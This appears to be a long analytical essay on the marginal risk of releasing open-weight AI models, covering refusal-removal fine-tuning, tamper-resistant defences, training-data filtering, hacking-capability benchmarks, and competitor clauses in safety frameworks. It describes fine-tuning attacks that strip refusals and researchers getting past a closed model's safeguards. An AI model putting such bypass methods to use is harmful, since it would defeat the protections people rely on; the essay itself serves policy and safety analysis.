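S_safe is the score after safety training alone, S_helpful is the score after helpfulness training alone, and S_both is the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. A persistence of 0 means that helpfulness training erased the gain from safety training, and 1 means that it erased none of it. Persistence averaged 0.84 at both training settings and ranged from 0.64 to 1.05 across individual models.

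"Safety" in this study mostly means taking care with legitimate requests. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's medication without giving the new dose, and a safe agent asks for the dose instead of guessing. All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested as shipped scored poorly on this kind of caution, so the safety training that persisted was the training Plaut had added. The study used a single benchmark, and Plaut hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was too weak to change much.

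Refusal of harmful requests appears easy to lose by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples that contained only safe responses, many of them refusals. Llama-3.1-8B nevertheless went from answering none of the biological weapons questions to answering 86%. A company that fine-tuned an open model this way for its customers could unknowingly offer a service that answers dangerous questions.

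Plaut's result gives some hope that well-meaning developers can adapt an agent without making it careless. It offers little reassurance about someone who wants to remove the refusals, because that person chooses the training data, checks the result and tries again if the model still refuses.

### Can developers make safeguards last?

Researchers have so far had little success in training models to refuse in ways that resist tampering. Hossain and colleagues tested five published versions of Llama 3 8B that had such defences, and they themselves applied seven defences to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. The TAR method did slightly better than most, but the published TAR model scored about 18% on a knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

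The defences worked better against weak attacks. When the researchers limited the amount of fine-tuning and made only 2% of the data harmful, the best version of one defence cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help prevent users from removing safeguards by accident, but an attacker has no reason to accept such limits. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome.

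Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model has worked much better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats from the training data. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier rechecked some of them. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that the filter had removed. Attackers had undone earlier defences within several hundred steps.

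The researchers acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much training. They expect attackers to struggle mainly with finding good data, since the harmless substitute they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to develop.

For agents, the main weakness of filtering is that it can't stop a model from using information it finds. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered the questions well. Adding a second defence prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. An agent with a search tool could find such text by itself. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the attacker could use the same search tool directly, so the agent may offer little extra help. That seems right when the agent only looks up a fact, but less so when it can combine many sources and act on them.

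*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It filtered medical documents out of the training data and, at intervals, used some of them to train the model to get worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed around 20 times as much fine-tuning data as with filtering alone to bring a model with about 1 billion parameters up to the level of an unfiltered one. The advantage was only threefold for the smallest model, which suggests that the method may work better at larger scale. But 20 times as much was still only about 2 million tokens. This doesn't show that the method is weaker than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, because *DETER* used smaller models and measured how well they predicted medical text, not how many questions they answered correctly.

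Filtering doesn't help with every kind of harm. Casper and colleagues report that it works for entire fields of science or engineering but not for narrow topics or for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. They also report that one attempt failed in gpt-oss. Bengio and colleagues likewise consider it more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes filtering as effective for limiting dual-use knowledge, but describes experiments as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results.

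Where filtering works, it lowers s, the success rate that remains after an attacker has removed every refusal, which refusal training cannot do. Releasing the weights could then add little risk even if closed agents refused consistently, and the case for release would not weaken when the providers of closed agents improved their safeguards.

Hacking is the hardest case for filtering, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can remove what attackers need and keep what defenders need. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges the difficulty with dual-use information but considers filtering safer than relying on refusals. It suggests that closed providers could offer the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. An open developer could publish only the filtered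 weights, but security teams like Hugging Face's would then lose much of what made GLM-5.2 useful to them.

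## How permanent release changes the comparison over time

A closed provider can patch, restrict or withdraw a model at any time, but nobody can change or recall every copy of published weights. The added risk of an open release may therefore grow after release day, because the closed service may be much stricter a year later while the open model remains available unchanged. Newer models reduce that added risk, because attackers who can get something better have little use for an old release.

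### A withdrawal and a release on consecutive days

A closed provider can withdraw a model within hours, as Anthropic did after a US order on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026. By that night it had disabled both models for every customer, three days after launching them. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the controls the US government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

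The think tank R Street points out in *Model Panic* that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day. No government could have reversed that release in the same way. An order to Z.ai might have closed its hosted service but would not have deleted the copies on other people's computers. Khawam (2026) makes the same point about export controls in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, though he thinks they can still work if applied only at the right chokepoints.

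Withdrawing a model is a blunt measure, though, and may not prevent much. The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. When Anthropic repeated the test on weaker models, several, including Kimi K2.7 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Withdrawing one model achieves little if people can get the same help from another, so every release of an open model with a particular skill also makes it less useful to withdraw a closed model with that skill.

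Before Fable 5 came back on July 1, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. The 99% figure covers only that technique. Still, the closed service had changed in under three weeks, so a comparison based on its June safeguards would already have been out of date.

### The same release after the closed service improves

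The earlier illustration can show what such a change does to the marginal risk of a release. Suppose a developer publishes an open model when the closed agent never refuses and its provider stops half of the successful attempts. Harm through the closed service, H_c, is then 250 completed tasks a year, and the release adds 45. Later, the provider trains its agent to refuse 90% of harmful requests:

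H_c = 1,000 × (1 − 0.9) × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 25

Marginal risk = 0.3 × (400 − 25) = 112.5

The open model is the same as before, but it now adds two and a half times as much harm. Better filters would have the same effect. If the agent still never refused but the provider stopped 95% of its successes, H_c would also be 25. For hacking, better filters may be the more likely change, since nearly all the closed models' refusals in CyberDualEval came from the providers' systems.

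Total harm still falls, from 295 to 137.5, so improving the closed service is worthwhile even after the release. Without the release, harm would have fallen from 250 to 25. The new refusals don't affect the 30% of attackers who have moved to the open model, and those attackers now complete 120 of the 137.5 tasks.

The calculation also assumes that the share of attackers who switch stays at 30% when the closed agent gets stricter. Some of those it newly refuses would probably look for an alternative. If the share rose to 50%, the release would add 187.5 completed tasks a year.

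A developer can't know on release day how strict closed services will become, but can calculate the added risk for several scenarios. If closed services' refusals improve after six months, the release in this example adds about 79 completed tasks in its first year and 112.5 in each later year, until something replaces it. An estimate that used only the release-day baseline would give 45 for every year. Closed services can also get worse, as when Grok 4.5 scored lower on security than Grok 4.3. If that happened across closed services in general, an old open release would add less risk than its developer had estimated.

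### When a newer model replaces an old one

Suppose another developer now publishes an open model that succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the old one. Attackers using the old model can switch to the better one, so the old model no longer adds any marginal risk, even though its weights remain available. If this happens six months after the closed service improved, the old release adds about 56 completed tasks during those months and none afterwards.

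This favours release, especially in a field where models become outdated within months. But total harm has risen from 137.5 to 197.5 because the attackers who switched now have a better model. The new model adds 60 when the old one is already available, and the old one adds nothing once the new one is available. Without either model, total harm would be 25, so together they add 172.5. Estimating the marginal risk of each release on the assumption that the other model is available misses most of that increase. A developer who argues that a rival will soon publish something better may be right about its own release, but if every developer reasons this way, none of them counts the combined harm.

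Attackers will switch from an old open model to a newer closed one only if they can get the closed model to comply. If its provider blocks them, they will keep using the old weights, even if the closed model is far more capable.

Old weights can also become more capable. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. Anyone with GLM-5.2's weights, enough computing power and the right expertise could try something similar. People may therefore later get a higher success rate from the same weights than they did on release day.

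The danger from a released model also changes as the world around it does. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 forum post about models that could help amateurs make biological weapons, expects the danger to grow as people design worse viruses and publish the details. Better screening by companies that make DNA to order would reduce it. The post estimates that openly releasing such models would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly from a small chance of a severe pandemic, but calls this figure very uncertain. The estimate assumes that closed models have high-quality safeguards, so the release would add fewer deaths if closed models complied with harmful requests. The post still judges that the benefits to safety research probably outweigh the harm, because its author is more worried about losing control of later, more powerful AI.

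### How far open models trail closed ones

How soon attackers can get an unguarded version of a new skill depends on the capability lag, which is how long the best open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones. In its first public estimate for hacking, published in July 2026 as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at 4 to 7 months. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

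One part of the evidence is a set of 70 tasks that each test a specific skill, such as finding flaws, taking programs apart or breaking encryption. AISI rated 18 as suitable for technical people with little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts at every task. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

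AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", is a company network of about 20 computers. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few ranges. An agent may also stall because it can't sustain a long plan, rather than because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step.

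The open models were much cheaper to run:

| Models compared | One long run on a cyber range | Each task that both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

The price of a run doesn't measure its success, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's $1.19 run produced a weaker attack than Opus 4.5's $85 run. The last column gives a fairer comparison because both models solved those tasks every time. These costs are estimates from the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models through other companies, so actual costs may differ. Still, a large saving gives attackers a reason to switch to an open model even if a closed agent would comply, and lets them make more attempts for the same money.

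The true lag may be slightly shorter than the estimated 4 to 7 months because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. The tests cover only hacking, and they could not show whether open models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

In late September, over five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3 could also build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored about as well on a separate index of hacking ability, from the research organisation Epoch AI, as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch and AISI measure ability differently, so the two estimates don't show whether the lag has changed since July.

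### Kimi K3 and the missing safeguards

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated in August. It reports results on ExploitBench, a set of tasks built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 produced no full exploits, which let an attacker run code of their choice, in 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models produced 20 on average. K3 did earn credit for earlier stages of an exploit, and its overall score was 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

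On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven of ten. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in any of these tests.

However, the closed models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off, as in CAISI's capability tests of GLM-5.2. The assessment therefore compares the models' capabilities, not the help the public could get from them with those safeguards on.

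If a closed agent can complete the attack in The Last Ones 70% of the time, but its safeguards stop more than six out of every seven attempts that would have succeeded, public users will succeed less than 10% of the time. K3, which succeeded once in ten attempts, would then do better than the closed service. One success is too little evidence for a precise rate, and The Last Ones has no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attack. But a model that is clearly behind the closed frontier can still add risk if the frontier models are well guarded.

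The security company Irregular ran K3 on its own hardware and also found it well ahead of GLM-5.2. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 is the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly evaluated model had solved one by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. K3 had no confirmed successes on a harder set that involves looking for unknown flaws in real software. Irregular concludes that open models' lag behind closed ones may be shrinking on some long tasks, but that the best closed models remain clearly better at the hardest ones.

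Those closed models have since moved further ahead. On December 1, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had solved its hardest range in every completed run. This range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike it, no planted route. AISI again switched off the safeguards against hacking. GPT-6 Astra was among the models that refused every risky request in CyberDualEval, so an attacker limited to its public version may still get more help from K3.

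### What a few months are worth to defenders

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. Anthropic tried to use the time this way by giving Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. By Anthropic's count, they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 followed within months, so defenders had only a short head start. An open developer can extend it by delaying the release of its weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 to allow for safety testing and first gave the model only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

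Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they have installed the fix, and publishing a fix can reveal the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before the fixes had reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. A head start of several months helps defenders clear a backlog of old flaws, but once an open model can do this, they also need to deliver every new fix faster.

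The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the lag between closed and open models is one reason not to campaign for a ban on open weights. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that closed models have stayed about six months ahead for several years, which leaves time to warn people and prepare. He expects criminals to use open models for hacking, and governments to respond quickly once the damage becomes obvious. He thinks trying to persuade governments earlier would use up political goodwill and probably fail. He reasons the same way about biological weapons, expecting AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and the first deaths to bring a crackdown.

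A later crackdown can't recall models that developers have already published. It can stop new releases and discourage companies from hosting old ones, but attackers would keep the best open model available at that point. Alexander's plan therefore depends on the early harms arriving while that model is still fairly weak. He acknowledges that this might not happen with biological weapons, because attempts are so rare that there may be none before AI becomes far more dangerous. Lambert (2026) points out in *6 months to live for open models* that a national ban would also have gaps, because attackers could easily get a banned model if other countries still allowed it.

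Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is more favourable to open models. In April 2026, he called a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models a good balance between safety and a useful open ecosystem. AISI estimates the delay at 4 to 7 months, mostly below that range. His case, in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, also rests on the cost of running the largest models. He guessed that a model like Mythos might need about 100 high-end graphics processors, at around $10,000 a day. This would mean that far fewer people could run it than download it.

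That would limit use by amateurs, at least until somebody made a smaller model with the same skills or rented out access to a large one. It would be a weaker barrier for organised criminals. Lambert's figure was a rough guess for a hypothetical model with eight trillion parameters, while K3 has 2.8 trillion. Lee's exploits cost about a tenth of Lambert's daily figure. Cost reduces the number of attackers who switch to an open model, but it probably deters the least capable ones first.

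Lambert's July essay also objects that closed models are less secure than their developers suggest. People gained unauthorised access to Mythos even when only a small group was supposed to have it, and users keep finding jailbreaks for hosted models. These failures strengthen the baseline argument for open release, but a provider can usually cut off an intruder or repair a filter. It could not withdraw a stolen copy of the weights, so if theft is likely, keeping a model closed only delays the loss of control. Even then, a thief such as a foreign intelligence service might keep the weights to itself, and far fewer people would have them than after an open release.

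Open models can also help defenders, as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face. Lambert suggests that organisations could fine-tune a capable open model to find flaws in their own software, and he considers it unsustainable to rely on one private company for the security of essential infrastructure. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic opposed a blanket ban but disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Its main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a defence takes years. If so, a half-year lag is worth far less in biology than in software. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate because it sells closed models, but it is still true that a patch can be released faster than a population can be vaccinated.

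The months after GLM-5.3's release offer an early and ambiguous test. Lambert wrote in the autumn that releasing Mythos's weights in April would have been more or less fine, because it would have accelerated cyberattacks without causing a step change. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its weights came out he saw little public evidence of serious new harm. Then came a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on October 30, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said that he was nervous about it and that "fine" may have been the wrong word. Disclosures can rise because defenders are finding more flaws, and nothing he cites attributes the hacks to an open model. But the lack of visible disaster in the first month is also weak evidence about the risk from weights that attackers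 can keep using until something better replaces them.

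## Whether a weak closed product is a fair standard

Someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights can ask how much harm the release would add, or whether the resulting level of harm would be acceptable. The low-marginal-risk reading answers the first question and the weak-baseline reading answers the second, so both can be right. In the earlier illustration with a completely unguarded closed agent, the release adds no harm, but attackers complete 500 harmful tasks a year with or without it.

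The two sides still disagree about what to do. A supporter of release would publish the weights, because withholding them would not prevent the 500 tasks. A critic would fix the closed agent first, because a later fix would achieve less once the weights are public. They also disagree about whether to treat the closed agent's weakness as fixed. That weakness results from a company's decisions, which the company can reverse and which may depend on what open developers release.

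### Baselines with and without modern AI

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. A pre-AI baseline is fixed and might assume that people have only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available, so it rises whenever somebody releases a more dangerous one.

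Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing some attack with 2023 tools, 10% with the most helpful agent now available, and 11% with a new open-weight model. Measured against the post-AI baseline of 10%, publishing the weights would add an estimated one percentage point to the novice's chance of success. The nine-point increase over the pre-AI baseline of 2% is an estimate of how much AI helps the novice altogether, including help that was available before the release.

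Neither figure can replace the other. An exact copy of the existing agent, equally easy to get and equally unmonitored, would score eight points against the pre-AI baseline, even though blocking it would protect nobody. It would score zero against the post-AI baseline, which would hide the fact that novices are now five times as likely to succeed as in 2023.

Weak refusal in closed agents affects only the post-AI figure. If a developer measures its model against 2023 tools, a competitor's compliant agent does not reduce the added risk it finds.

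A "post-AI" baseline still leaves open which AI systems to count. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the baseline might include a company's own earlier systems or only its competitors', and that it is unclear whether to include systems that competitors are expected to release. If companies did include them, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

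### Two ways for standards to slip

Chen and Alaga warn that under post-AI baselines every model can look safe by comparison while the total risk becomes unacceptable. A short calculation shows how. Suppose all developers accept a release if it raises expected harm by no more than 5%, measured against the level at the time. Harm starts at 100 units a year. After ten releases that each use the full allowance, it is:

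100 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 163

After ten releases, total harm has risen by about 63%, even though every release followed the rule. If each release had added 5% of the original level, the rise would have been 50%. The rest comes from the baseline, which rises with each release, so the first release adds 5 units and the tenth adds nearly 8, though both count as 5%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms for a related reason. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more additional deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks already kill many more people.

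The rule is also easy to get around, because a developer that wants to raise the risk by 10% can do it in two releases. It doesn't limit the pace of releases either, so ten companies with one release each could cause the full 63% rise in a year. Nothing in the rule itself would stop that rise, though the example isn't a forecast, since defences may improve between releases and some new models add no risk.

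Williams and colleagues describe this gradual build-up and a faster way to reach the same result. In the faster one, companies measure themselves against competitors, so the least careful company sets the standard for everybody. If one company drops its safeguards, the others have a justification for dropping theirs, and a commercial incentive too, because safeguards take time and money. Williams and colleagues consider both plausible unless a regulator steps in or somebody tracks the total.

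Mistakes would speed up either process. A company can overestimate what a competitor's model can do or miss some of the safeguards around it. Competitors may keep their safeguards secret, and outsiders who test a hosted agent can see its refusals but not most of its monitoring. A company that judged a competitor by a refusal benchmark could therefore lower its own safeguards to match a weakness the competitor doesn't have.

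### When each side cites the other

Open and closed developers can also use each other as an excuse, and closed developers already refer to open models. In its 2025 framework, Microsoft says it considers how much capability a model adds beyond existing tools, including "currently available open-weights models". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises this for making Microsoft's risk assessment depend on other companies' tolerance for risk. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows weaker security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker protection. Anthropic, as described earlier, lets Fable 5 look for software flaws that many other models can find.

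If open developers in turn cite closed agents that comply, the reasoning becomes circular. An open developer publishes a model because a closed agent already performs some harmful task. A closed provider then stops blocking that task because anyone can download a model that does it. The next open developer cites the unblocked service, and nobody has had to decide whether the task should be available at all.

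A release that sets this off adds more harm than the usual calculation shows. In the first row of the earlier table, the closed agent refuses 40% of attempts, its provider stops half of the successes, and an open release raises harm from 150 completed tasks to 225. Suppose the provider responds by loosening its filters, so that it stops only 20% of the successes. Harm is then:

0.7 × 240 + 0.3 × 400 = 288

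The release has added 138 tasks instead of 75, and more than a third of the harm after the release still comes from people using the open model. A full estimate of marginal risk would include the provider's loosening of its filters, since that would not have happened without the release. Part of the dispute between the two readings is therefore about how far ahead to estimate. An estimate that holds competitors' behaviour fixed leaves out the effect that critics of the post-AI baseline worry about most.

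### Competitor clauses in 2025

Several companies have written comparisons with competitors into their safety frameworks, the documents that set out when a model needs stronger protection. Williams and colleagues found such provisions, explicit or implied, in at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025. Three examples show how much these provisions can differ.

| Company and date | What the framework allows | Conditions or limits |
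|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjusting safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones | The change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Lowering safeguards if a competitor passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
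| Meta, February 2025 | Treating a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model" | Meta leaves unclear how it applies the test |

OpenAI attached the most conditions. It also promised to confirm the competitor's lapse rigorously, announce any adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. That last promise limits a race between closed companies to weaken safeguards, because a company that made it could not go as low as the weakest competitor. It limits OpenAI much less when the competitor's model has open weights, because anyone can remove that model's refusals and almost any safeguard would be stronger. The main remaining limit would be OpenAI's condition that total risk not rise meaningfully, and the evidence on switching and on combining models shows that this is hard to establish.

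Suppose two available models could each make the same attack possible. Taken literally, Meta's test would treat neither as critical, because the attack would still be possible if either one were removed. A closed agent that was capable enough and complied with harmful requests could therefore exempt an open model from the threshold, however dangerous both were.

Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024. Under the 2023 version, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

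### The rules in late 2026

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will maintain or improve its existing protections against helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It won't commit to following the stricter industry-wide recommendations on its own, but it aims to follow them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

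In 2025, Anthropic's demanding rules applied unless a competitor was careless. Now its less demanding plans apply by default, and the demanding rules apply only if competitors are careful. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. It says this has not yet happened, so the change anticipates weak competitors.

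The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads version 3 as dropping a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models if somebody else has done so first. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* is more sympathetic, arguing that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. But it also raises the concern that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

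OpenAI's April 2025 clause seems to have remained in force into the autumn of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said in August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used that framework to classify Astra as the company's first model with critical hacking capability, and linked to the 2025 version.

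OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), for meeting legal requirements in California and the EU. One of its thresholds for biological and chemical threats depends on how much a model helps novices compared with tools available in 2021. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. Both are pre-AI baselines in Chen and Alaga's sense, and they keep a dangerous model from falling below a threshold just because similar models already exist.

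A company uses these fixed baselines to decide whether a model counts as dangerous, but a competitor clause can still affect what protections it then requires. The company can therefore use a pre-AI baseline for the first decision and a post-AI baseline for the second, which may explain some of the confusion that Chen and Alaga found. Not all of OpenAI's tiers have a fixed baseline. Its lowest hacking tier, for example, covers help equivalent to "publicly available resources", a category that could grow as developers release more models.

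### What the EU's code permits

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can show that they comply with the AI Act. Commitment 6 covers security, which includes protecting a model's weights from theft. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing a company to compare its model with open models for this purpose. That makes sense, because a thief gains little from stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download.

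Refusals and misuse filters are safety measures, which fall under Commitment 5. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether a company may judge these measures against a competitor's. The code's allowance for security therefore does not clearly support an open developer who argues that a closed agent's weak refusals make a release acceptable.

Other requirements also fit the argument badly. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the code requires developers to set limits on acceptable risk and leave a safety margin. The margin has to allow for models becoming more capable after the assessment and for people getting around or switching off the safeguards. With open weights, somebody will almost certainly do both. The paper adds that if risk remains unacceptable, developers should add protections, halt deployment or recall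 the model, but they cannot recall published weights.

### The case for comparing with the world as it is

The best argument for a post-AI baseline is that withholding an open model can deprive people of its benefits without preventing any harm. This would happen if attackers could already use a closed agent that is equally capable, costs no more, never refuses and has no effective monitoring, and if the release would not lead any closed provider to tighten or loosen its safeguards.

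Someone who finds the existing level of harm intolerable has no reason to accept that loss, since blocking the release would not reduce the harm. A fixed limit on total risk could protect the companies that caused the problem. They would keep selling the compliant agents that used up the limit, while the limit would keep out a newcomer with an equally dangerous open model.

The lost benefits can be large. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that users of open models can test them for hidden flaws, adapt them to local needs and keep private data on their own machines. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama models. Someone who runs a model locally doesn't have to send data to anyone, while users of a closed service have to trust the company to keep their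 data private.

AI Frontiers would therefore permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when there is strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Those measures don't have to involve the model. For example, banks can block suspicious payments, software companies can fix flaws, and suppliers can control the materials for weapons. The article also supports requiring developers of the most advanced models to obtain outside evaluations and document their release decisions.

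The article accepts that an open model is easier to misuse than a closed equivalent and that access restrictions and filters measurably lower several risks. But it argues that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, so open models had not materially raised catastrophic risk. This argument rests on total risk being low, in which case the choice between a pre-AI and a post-AI baseline matters little.

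This premise has become much less plausible for hacking. GLM-5.3 can build sophisticated exploits on its own, and Anthropic has described criminals using closed agents to steal data on a large scale. A supporter of release can still argue that a particular model adds little to what attackers have now, but this defence is weaker than it was in August 2025 because it no longer implies that the overall risk is small.

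If the closed provider stops some attacks, or might start to, withholding the open model prevents some harm. Supporters of release then have to show that its benefits are worth the added harm, and they can't do that by pointing to the closed agent's weak refusals alone.

### Should other people's carelessness count?

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) accept that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but they object to making it the only test, because a closed agent is a temporary baseline for a permanent release. They also warn that using existing models as the baseline could make total risk grow exponentially, as it does under the 5% rule. They are especially critical of justifying an open release because it adds only a little more risk than the developer's previous one, which they call a slippery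 slope.

They recommend leaving a margin of safety, particularly for open weights. For instance, if a company sets its danger threshold for help with weapons at the level of a human expert, an open developer might set its limit halfway to that level. Such a limit works best before any model has crossed it. Once attackers can freely use models beyond the limit, enforcing it against a new release that adds nothing to what they can already do has the drawback that supporters of release object to. Enforcing it may still discourage later releases that would add to what attackers can do.

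Other critics object on moral grounds to judging a release by comparison with someone else's carelessness. If a laboratory that works with dangerous viruses had a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, hardly anyone would say its conduct was acceptable because another laboratory was just as careless.

The comparison is a good reply to the excuse that everyone else is doing it, but a weaker reply to a proper estimate of marginal risk. One such laboratory has about an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two have about 21%. The second adds nearly as much danger as the first, so its marginal risk is high. But an open model that attackers would use only in place of an equally good closed agent adds no attacks. The comparison fits better if the open model brings in new attackers or makes new attacks possible when combined with the closed agent. It also fits accidents, which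 tend to increase with the number of people using a careless product.

Williams and colleagues, comparing AI with aviation, find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Safety limits in aviation and nuclear power don't rise for other companies when one has an accident. Ziosi and colleagues report that the US limit for failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely is one in a billion per flight hour. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable.

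But grounding an unsafe plane protects its passengers, whereas withholding a redundant model protects nobody. Aviation regulators can also ground every unsafe plane, including a competitor's. The comparison therefore supports a common limit on risk, enforced against both closed and open developers. It gives weaker support for enforcing that limit only against the next open release while closed agents that comply with harmful requests stay on the market.

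Some industries use relative standards. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous overall than the existing state of the art. The argument about weak closed agents makes a different comparison, because "state of the art" does not mean the worst product on sale. In biosecurity, people sometimes consider the added risk of research on a virus fairly low if several laboratories already work with it. But those laboratories are under strict oversight, and Williams and colleagues say AI companies are not.

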